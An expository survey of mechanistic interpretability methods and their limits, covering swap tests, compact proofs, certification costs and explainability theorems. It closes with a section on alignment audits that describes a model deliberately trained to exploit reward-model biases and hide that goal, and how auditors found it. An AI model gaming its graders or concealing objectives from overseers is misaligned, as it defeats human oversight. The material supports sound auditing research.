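Even induction heads can have different roles in different models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers used a standard score to select 16 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. On the labelling task, these heads kept the readers' attention on the first token, and removing them raised the margin by about 1. Someone who inferred the heads' role from their attention pattern alone would have expected the margin to fall.

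## Describing one network at several levels and checking that the levels agree

A correct description of what part of a network attends to can give the wrong idea of what that part contributes, as with the 16 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains, so many of them describe one system at several levels and check each description against the others.

### Marr's three levels

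The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing a system that processes information, with a different question to answer at each level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. The same questions apply to how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Haiku on 36 + 59 |
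|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | Adds prices | Adds two numbers |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow, and how does it represent the information? | Adds the last decimal digits first and carries | Looks up the last digit, estimates the size and combines the two |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | Neurons, attention heads and their weights |

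The implementation level is exact. Anyone with all of Haiku's weights could reproduce its answers, but they would not learn from reading the weights that Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size along separate paths. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that this map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. A network's weights are no easier to read than the worm's map, though they are a better starting point because they also specify the strength of each connection.

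A description at the computational level is the easiest to understand, but it predicts the wrong output for some inputs. "It adds" correctly predicts a cash register's totals until one has too many digits for the display. Predicting what happens then requires knowing how the register stores numbers. Similarly, GPT-J gets about one in five sums of small numbers wrong, and "it adds" doesn't predict which ones.

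Each level also limits what can be true at the others. Researchers who know exactly what a system does can rule out every algorithm that would do something else, as well as any that its parts could not carry out if they know what those parts can do. For instance, the Clock algorithm is a poor candidate for a network whose attention weights cannot vary.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method works on, such as single neurons or attention heads. They can test this assumption with evidence from a neighbouring level. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing can check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information. If the finding is instead a pattern across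 a whole layer, the researcher can check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

While a mouse waits to make a movement, a region in each half of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings from single neurons would not have shown. They also cite work on language models in which the algorithm stayed roughly the same during training and across model sizes, while the parts that carried it out, including attention heads, changed.

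### Whether there is one right decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network need not have a single correct set of parts. Researchers often write as if it did, an assumption the paper calls the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A mechanistic account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, and another mechanistic account can explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane.

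On this view, the best way to divide a network into parts depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it handles new inputs or detect deception. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is a failure only if there should be one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues would judge each list by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

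This is a good defence of descriptions at different levels, because they can all be true at once. It is a weaker defence of rival descriptions at the same level. The Clock and the Pizza predict different errors, so a researcher who wants to know which sums a particular network will get wrong has to choose between them. Using several levels also means that someone has to show that the proposed algorithm describes the same computation as the weights.

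### Swapping one value between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether the levels agree. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, presents it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. A person or an animal sees two pairs of items and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in the same way. Two squares and two smiling faces get a "yes", because the items match in both pairs. A diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one also get a "yes", because the items differ in both. Two squares and two different faces get a "no". The obvious algorithm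 has three steps:

1. Decide whether the first two items are the same.
2. Decide whether the last two items are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if the two decisions agree.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that does this when each item is a 0 or a 1. If the items are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, the first four neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

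The sum d = h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the difference within the first pair, and e = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. Four more neurons combine these, and the output is

y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The proposed mapping links the algorithm's first decision to h₁ and h₂, and its second to h₃ and h₄. In each case "same" corresponds to two equal values.

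To test the mapping, a researcher swaps an intermediate value between two inputs:

1. Run the network on 1, 1 and 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second does not, so d = 0, e = 1 and y = 0.01, which means "no".
2. Run it on another input, 1, 0 and 0, 0, where the first pair differs. Record h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.
3. Use the algorithm to predict the effect of a swap. If the first decision changes to "different" while the second stays "different", the answer should become "yes".
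4. Run the network on the original input again, but set h₁ and h₂ to the recorded values. Now d = 1 and e = 1, so y = 0, which means "yes", as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps whose results the algorithm predicts correctly. Here it is 100% across all pairs of inputs made of 0s and 1s. A poor mapping can also score fairly well. Linking the first decision to h₁ alone would still give the right prediction for 11 of the 16 combinations of first pairs, or 69%. Some of the failures occur when the recorded pair is 0, 1, because the difference between those two values shows up only in h₂.

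Even a perfect score holds only for the inputs tested. If the items can be any numbers, the formula for y gives a wrong "no" whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. For example, the items differ within both of the pairs (200, 0) and (1, 0), but y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. This mistake follows from the weights, but nobody could predict it from the three-step algorithm.

A researcher could add the exception to the algorithm, which would make the account more accurate but less simple. Or they could keep the simple algorithm and say that the network sometimes misjudges a pair. Geiger and colleagues see a case for the simple version because it may be a better guide to new situations, and because the idea of an error only makes sense relative to what the network is supposed to be doing.

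Trained networks are rarely this tidy. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier experiments on a network that had learned the same task found no match between the algorithm and groups of neurons, but did find one after a rotation. A rotation replaces the neurons with new axes, each a weighted mixture of neurons, and the swap is then made along some of those axes. An automatic search adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The search therefore optimizes for a match, and how easily it finds one depends on which mappings it may use.

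### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce identical activity in any layer.
- Some activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
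- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.
- The network performs the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer's activity still identifies the input. The mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and set the activity so that the later layers output that answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network need not have done so.

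Such a mapping might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds: one that assigns single neurons, a rotation, and a flexible mapping that is itself a small neural network. They trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on the task with two pairs. With a rotation, the swap accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate decisions were no longer there. With the flexible mapping, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, but it also exceeded 80% in networks with random weights, which had never learned the task.

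They did the same with GPT-2's name task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then picks the other name. A flexible mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them.

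The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. Let A, B and C stand for three comparisons, each true or false. The expressions "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always have the same value but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the steps of the first expression in its second layer, and another to store the steps of the second expression there. They then tested both algorithms on each network at that layer.

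| Steps built into the network | Swap accuracy for the built-in algorithm, with a rotation | For its rival, with a rotation | With a flexible mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| "B", "A or C" | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% for both |

The rotation identified the right algorithm, which the flexible mapping could not do. Flexible mappings also failed on one algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping tried. When the training data was cut from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the mapping exceeded 99% on those 1,000 swaps, so it could memorise a small set of answers but not find a general rule.

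### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that more than one explanation can fit the evidence even without flexible mappings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

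Starting from circuits, the researchers found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activity above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. Both readings are accurate, so the choice depends on how the rest of the circuit uses the neuron, and often more than one choice works.

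The search that started from algorithms tested only two candidates and found 159 mappings with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each candidate. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

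These totals overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. But some differences are substantive, since two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed. Choosing the simplest explanation did not settle the matter, because several could be equally simple. The networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute several gates at once, up to about four, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model does many things at once, so it may be less ambiguous than a network trained only on XOR. Nobody can check this by listing every explanation of a language model, but the one larger network that Méloux and colleagues tried, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

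Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Having two explanations of a network would be just as harmless if they agreed on every input and every intervention. The explanations of the XOR network agreed on the tests the researchers ran, but they could still disagree about an intervention nobody has tried.

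### Ruling out explanations that fit too easily

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues tested what simpler methods find in a network that has learned nothing. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Many patterns in its activity had statistically significant correlations with whether a review was positive, though these would probably not stay significant after a correction for the number of patterns tested. A probe trained on the network's activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which words go with bad reviews, even though the network has not worked out the sentiment itself.

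Their general account also helps to sort the possible remedies. An explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about the network, and its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If each question asks for the result of a swap, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then swap accuracy is 1 − L. A researcher who finds too many explanations with an error of zero can allow fewer kinds of explanation or ask harder questions. Dropping questions never helps, because an explanation that answers them all correctly also answers any subset.

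Allowing only rotations is a restriction of the first kind. It has some support, because later layers can easily use information that lies along a fixed direction, and Sutter and colleagues could use rotations to distinguish the built-in algorithm from its rival. In the largest Pythia model, a rotation's accuracy also rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But small networks sometimes store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. That is encouraging, but they may have known of none partly because most researchers look only for linear structure. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but admit that they cannot formally justify it.

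Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but they don't think every such match is a good explanation. A child who uses the three-step algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. An explanation of a network should likewise predict what it does with kinds of items that weren't used to find the mapping.

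The name task supports them. Sutter and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model on names that had not appeared while they trained the mapping. Even a flexible mapping failed on the random model, but on the trained model it was still perfect, and a rotation did reasonably well. The test has to be demanding enough, though. On the task with two pairs, fresh inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs did not expose the mapping, and some random networks still scored over 80%.

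Comparison with random networks is a safeguard that takes less computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on altered versions of the model, such as one with random weights throughout, one with a single random block, or an earlier checkpoint from training. Each version tests a different possible source of the result. With 20 random versions, a result stronger than all of theirs has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Several of these checks need no retraining and take no more computation than running the model once. They can show that a finding depends on training, but a wrong explanation of a trained network could also pass them.

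### Starting from behaviour

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), think researchers should start at the highest level of description. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation will leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

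Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that studying individual parts yields too little for the effort. A 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts did less well when the task's format changed slightly. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and take this as a sign that organisation matters more than individual parts.

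The argument about size is a sound objection to replacing a whole model with a paragraph, but it does not rule out a short account of one behaviour, or a long account that people consult a little at a time. The argument about rare cases counts against high-level summaries at least as much as against circuits. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, recommends adding a physicist's search for general laws to the biologist's study of circuits. A commenter on the essay objected that if one rhyming sentence can get a model past its safety training, a single variable averaged over millions of parameters cannot reveal the problem.

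The evidence from missing layers is also ambiguous. A model that still works without some layers may have parts that compensate for one another, and researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 by studying individual heads. The AI Frontiers article's list of disappointments also omits the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published two months earlier, which correctly predicted that swapping one state for another would change the capital the model named. Representation engineering needs checking at a lower level too, because the random version of BERT shows that a pattern can be readable even if the network hasn't computed it. A change in behaviour after strengthening a pattern is better evidence, but the change may come from something else that the pattern affects.

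Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that researchers neglect the higher levels is better supported. He et al. also find that most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation, with much less on what a model is doing and why. Marr thought that someone who wants to understand how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not feathers. Williams and colleagues recommend careful studies of where a model's behaviour breaks down, because these can rule out algorithms before anyone examines the model's internals. Swap tests depend on such work, since researchers can only use them to check algorithms that somebody has already proposed.

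Describing a network at several levels takes more work than describing it at one. Three levels need two mappings, each with its own tests, and He and colleagues doubt that a single study can usually cover all three. They suggest that each study state which level its main claim is about. The work need not take much computing. Sutter and colleagues' experiments on small networks ran for three weeks on ten ordinary computers, and those on the Pythia models ran for about 30 hours on one specialised chip. Human effort is harder to reduce, as the months spent on Chinchilla suggest.

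The mapping also makes the explanation longer, although diagrams of algorithms usually leave it out. The largest Pythia model in these experiments represents each token with 1,024 numbers per layer, and a rotation of 1,024 numbers has more than 500,000 adjustable values. The algorithm for the name task fits in a sentence, but the mapping that connects it to the model is far too long to read.

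## Proofs about small networks: what a shorter explanation costs

For very small networks, researchers can prove how much accuracy an explanation loses when it is shortened so that people can read it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then turned their explanation of these models into proofs about how accurate the models are.

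### How an explanation becomes a proof

Each model has one attention head and no neurons. The head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up. Given 5, 9, 10, 7, it puts roughly 76% of its attention on the 10 and 22% on the 9. It then copies what it attends to, so 10 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the "direct path", through which the last number affects the output without going through the head. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time.

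Each proof establishes that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. It consists of a computation on the model's weights that returns b, and a mathematical argument that this computation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

A computation that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless proof. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but checking all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs takes about 140 trillion operations. This amounts to writing out the full trace for every input. An explanation helps if it lets the proof skip cases. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, which is stricter than an ablation that substitutes an average value.

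### What each shortcut loses

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof in several ways, which build on one another:

1. They skip most sequences. If the model is right on 10, 5, 5, 7, on 10, 9, 9, 7 and on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 10, 5, 9, 7, because the head takes a weighted average. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the least favourable order.
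2. They group small numbers. Attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The proof can therefore lump together all numbers that are far enough below the largest, and assume the worst of them. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number comes too close to the largest.
3. They simplify the attention scores. The pattern "larger numbers score higher" is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern in the table of scores, so the proof calculates the main patterns and only puts a limit on the rest.
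4. They simplify the direct path in the same way.
5. They avoid multiplying together the matrices that produce the attention scores, and work out the limit from the separate matrices.

| Shortcuts used | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| 1 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| 1 and 2 | 2 million | 70.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 4 million | 67.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 2 million | 61.0% |
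| 1 to 5 | 2 million | 28.3% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. Skipping sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The last three shortcuts don't shorten the proof at this size. They slow the growth in proof length as models get larger, but Gross and colleagues found no good way to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

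Some of the lost accuracy comes from taking the worst case of each term separately. Suppose one term is +10 or −10, depending on the largest number, and another term is always its opposite. They add up to 0, but their separate worst cases add up to −20. Moving the part that depends on the largest number into the other term before taking the worst cases gives the right answer. Without this trick, the proof with the first two shortcuts guarantees only 34.9%. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the proof could be better.

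When Gross and colleagues compared models using the same kind of proof, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention followed the simple size pattern more closely. A good measure of faithfulness should show this relationship, though here it was loose. Across different kinds of proof, those that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees, because they used it to skip more of the calculation. A guarantee therefore helps in judging an explanation only when the length of the proof is also known.

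The computation saved grows quickly with the size of the problem. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that skips sequences took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Why small errors add up

The fall from 61.0% to 28.3% comes from individually small errors. The attention scores are the product of four matrices. In one model, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving what looked like noise. The product of these leftovers could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, a number scores about 7 more than the number below it, so the leftovers cannot change which number gets the most attention.

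However, establishing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which is the computation the proof was meant to avoid. A method that needs less computation multiplies together the most that each of the four matrices could stretch its input, which gives a limit of 43. That is equivalent to six steps in size, so the proof can no longer rule out that the model attends to 4 instead of 10. A measure of each matrix's size that needs even less computation gives a limit of 2,732, which is too high to rule anything out. A more careful method lowered the limit to 5.67 but still required multiplying some of the matrices.

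The worst-case figures assume that the noise in each matrix lines up with the noise in the next. In the trained model it doesn't, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often none exists. If they are right, a good explanation can fail to produce a good proof. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones.

### Proofs for other networks

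*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine two reorderings of a set of objects into one. Earlier researchers had explained these networks in incompatible ways. The paper converts its own explanation and the previous ones into proofs, on the principle that a more complete explanation should give a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. Its own explanation was more detailed and gave a stronger guarantee with a proof of the same length.

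*Modular addition without black-boxes* extends the approach to neurons. It treats each neuron in a Pizza network as a rectangle under a curve, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under the curve. There is a known limit on the error of this approximation, so the proof can bound what the neurons do without trying every pair of numbers.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that covers all of a model's layers at once. If εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

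εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input and eₗ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is already 10.23. For a full model, current crosscoders give limits too large to guarantee anything, although the limits for a single layer of neurons do say something.

Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because the proof tracks only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total at each neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce these overlaps raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. An explanation can therefore be made easier to prove things about without changing the model.

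In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verification software, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits. They computed upper bounds on how far transcoders and sparse autoencoders can depart from a language model when words are replaced with synonyms. These bounds grew in later layers. The largest errors they actually found grew too, so the software's overestimates cannot fully explain the increase.

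### What it costs to certify a claim by experiment

A guarantee can also come from experiments. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of experiments needed to test a claim about a network. An example is the claim that at most two attention heads carry the answer to a task. A pair of heads succeeds on a prompt if replacing their outputs with those from another prompt changes the model's answer to the other prompt's answer. The claim is true if some pair succeeds on more than a set share of prompts, such as 90%.

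The cost depends on a quantity called D*, which measures how well the experiments can distinguish the network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If the researcher accepts a probability α of certifying a false claim, the average number of interventions needed is at least

log(1/α) / D*

For a pair of heads with success rate p and a threshold of t,

D* = p log(p/t) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − t))

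With α = 0.05 and a threshold of 90%, a pair that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 180 interventions, while one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. Reducing the margin above the threshold from five percentage points to one thus multiplies the number of interventions by nearly 30. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. This happens when two networks give the same outputs by different means and only their outputs can be observed.

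Researchers often skip this calculation and measure a circuit's success on a batch of prompts instead. He and colleagues found that when a claim was wrong by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

They then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, first predicting how many interventions each test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. These counts exclude the search for promising heads, which took another eight million interventions.

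Showing that a circuit is minimal takes far more work than showing that it is sufficient, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set of heads. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

By this test, three heads are enough for the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The test covers only heads that deliver the answer at the last word, while the 26 include heads that help to work it out, so the results don't conflict. The certificate doesn't show what the heads do or that the circuit is complete.

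### Theorems about any explanation

Some researchers have looked for limits that apply to every model. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function with the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the two always agreed, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

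The explanation's worst error is therefore at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a classifier, that means a wrong label on at least one input, but for a model that outputs probabilities, it may mean only a difference in the last decimal place.

The theorem doesn't limit how often the explanation is wrong. The rule "output the largest number" is about as short as an explanation can be. For the average model that Gross and colleagues trained, it differs from the model's output on only about 13,400 of the 16.8 million sequences. If users never entered those sequences, the rule would match every output. Rao also argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour in one region of its inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of its behaviour on all inputs.

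Rao also considers models whose output changes smoothly. One can always explain such a model approximately by dividing the range of inputs into cells and listing one output for each. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 entries and ten inputs need 10 billion. The size of this table doesn't rule out a short explanation, since a smooth function may follow a simple formula.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the difficulty of the task. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is readable, and that explanation is completely faithful. Completely faithful means that someone could use the explanation to calculate the AI's probabilities for every input, as precisely as they liked. Readability is hard to define, so the proof uses only the fact that a readable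 explanation must be short. Apart from some small terms, the result is

average log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ average C(answer | question)

Log-perplexity is the number of bits needed to record the right answer using the AI's predictions, and it is low when the AI performs well. C(answer | question) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. The inequality makes sense because someone with the explanation could work out the AI's probabilities and use them to give likely answers short codes. The explanation and the code would together be enough to recover the answer, so their combined length cannot be less than C(answer | question).

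Suzuki and Wang prove that a more obvious measure of the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes its true probabilities, doesn't give a valid limit. Suppose a coin's probability of heads begins 0.500 and continues with a million patternless digits. Computing that probability exactly takes a very long program, but an AI that always predicts "one half" does almost as well as possible, and those two words explain it completely.

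The inequality that does hold is weak when applied to one question at a time. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so C(answer | question) is never much more than the answer's length. If a chatbot's answers average a page, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than about a page. Treating thousands of questions as one long input can give a stronger limit, as long as the answers don't all follow from a few short rules.

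Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will be incomplete. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show which parts matter or how much an explanation of them would leave out. Neither theorem concerns a model's internal steps. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the shortest program for a task may be impossible to read.

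### Description length and other virtues

Description length is easier to work with, because it counts the bits in an explanation that somebody has written. For the models that find the largest number, the basic rule takes a few words, and adding a list of exceptions could make it exact. Each exception would need 24 bits to identify the sequence and 6 to give the model's answer, so 13,400 exceptions would take about 400,000 bits. The model's 8,320 weights take about 270,000 bits. Unless the exceptions follow a pattern, the completed rule would be longer than the model it explains.

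Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of steps in the calculation, whereas description length is the number of words that specify the calculation. An explanation can be short by either measure without being short by the other. For example, "try every input" is a very short instruction, but carrying it out for 20 numbers is impossible in practice.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list simplicity as one of several virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. Others include accuracy on the data already collected, fruitfulness (success on new data) and unification (connecting separate observations). "It outputs the largest number" is shorter than "it attends to larger numbers and copies them", and both describe the model's ordinary outputs. But only the longer version helps a reader see where the model might fail. When the input is 10, 9, 9, 9, the three nines together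 get 47% of the attention, almost as much as the 10. The longer explanation also held for 604 further models, including ones that handle 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these virtues into account.

They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Suppose an explanation holds that the model outputs the largest number except in 0.08% of cases, when it picks another number at random. Under this explanation, each mistake in the data costs about 16 bits of accuracy. Listing that mistake as an exception adds 30 bits of complexity, so it makes the explanation worse if the sequence occurs once in the data and better if it occurs twice. The formula takes no account of the harm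 a mistake could do, so it would leave out a rare exception even if that exception were dangerous.

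## Relying on partial explanations in safety audits

Alignment audits exist to catch rare but dangerous exceptions. Investigators search a model for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies, usually before its developer releases it. To test how well audits work, researchers can give a model a secret fault and see whether other people find it, as Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

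### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of doing whatever it believes reward models will score highly. A reward model is a network that grades a language model's responses during training, and it may give high grades for bad reasons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of training:

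1. The model learned from text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

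The preferences left out of the second stage showed whether the model had learned a goal or only a set of habits. One was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model wrote such verses more and more often as it trained on other preferences, although nobody had trained it to write them.

Marks and colleagues then had four teams investigate the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. The methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and a trick that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. When it writes as the user, the model may reveal things it has learned to hide as the assistant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) praises the exercise but calls it an imperfect test, because the teams had a dataset in which a small fraction of documents were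 obviously suspicious, and some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

Lindsey and colleagues later drew attribution graphs of the same model, knowing its goal in advance. They found a feature that is active in ordinary text almost only where the invented study or its list of preferences comes up. But it was active on all 100 short prompts they formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one of the same prompts, a request for a poem. The idea had apparently become part of the model's assistant character. Suppressing this feature and several related ones changed the model's behaviour.

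| Prompt | Biased response | Normal model | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Adds advice to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | Adds a reminder to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient, in one word | "Chocolate" | Given | Becomes "vegetables" |

In the soup graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from features for things like herbs, which contributed to that answer without involving the reward-model features. Training had given the model both the goal of pleasing reward models and a separate habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. "It wants to please reward models" is therefore a true but incomplete explanation of the model, and an engineer who removed only the goal might find that some of the habits remained.

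### Finding a problem and ruling one out

An auditor can find a problem by correctly explaining just one part of the mechanism. Someone who discovers the reward-model feature can suppress it, see the extra verses become much rarer, and report a hidden goal without noticing the herb features. To rule out hidden goals, an auditor has to show that nothing outside the explanation could produce one, even on very rare inputs. The proofs about small networks meet this standard, but nobody can yet write one for a large language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

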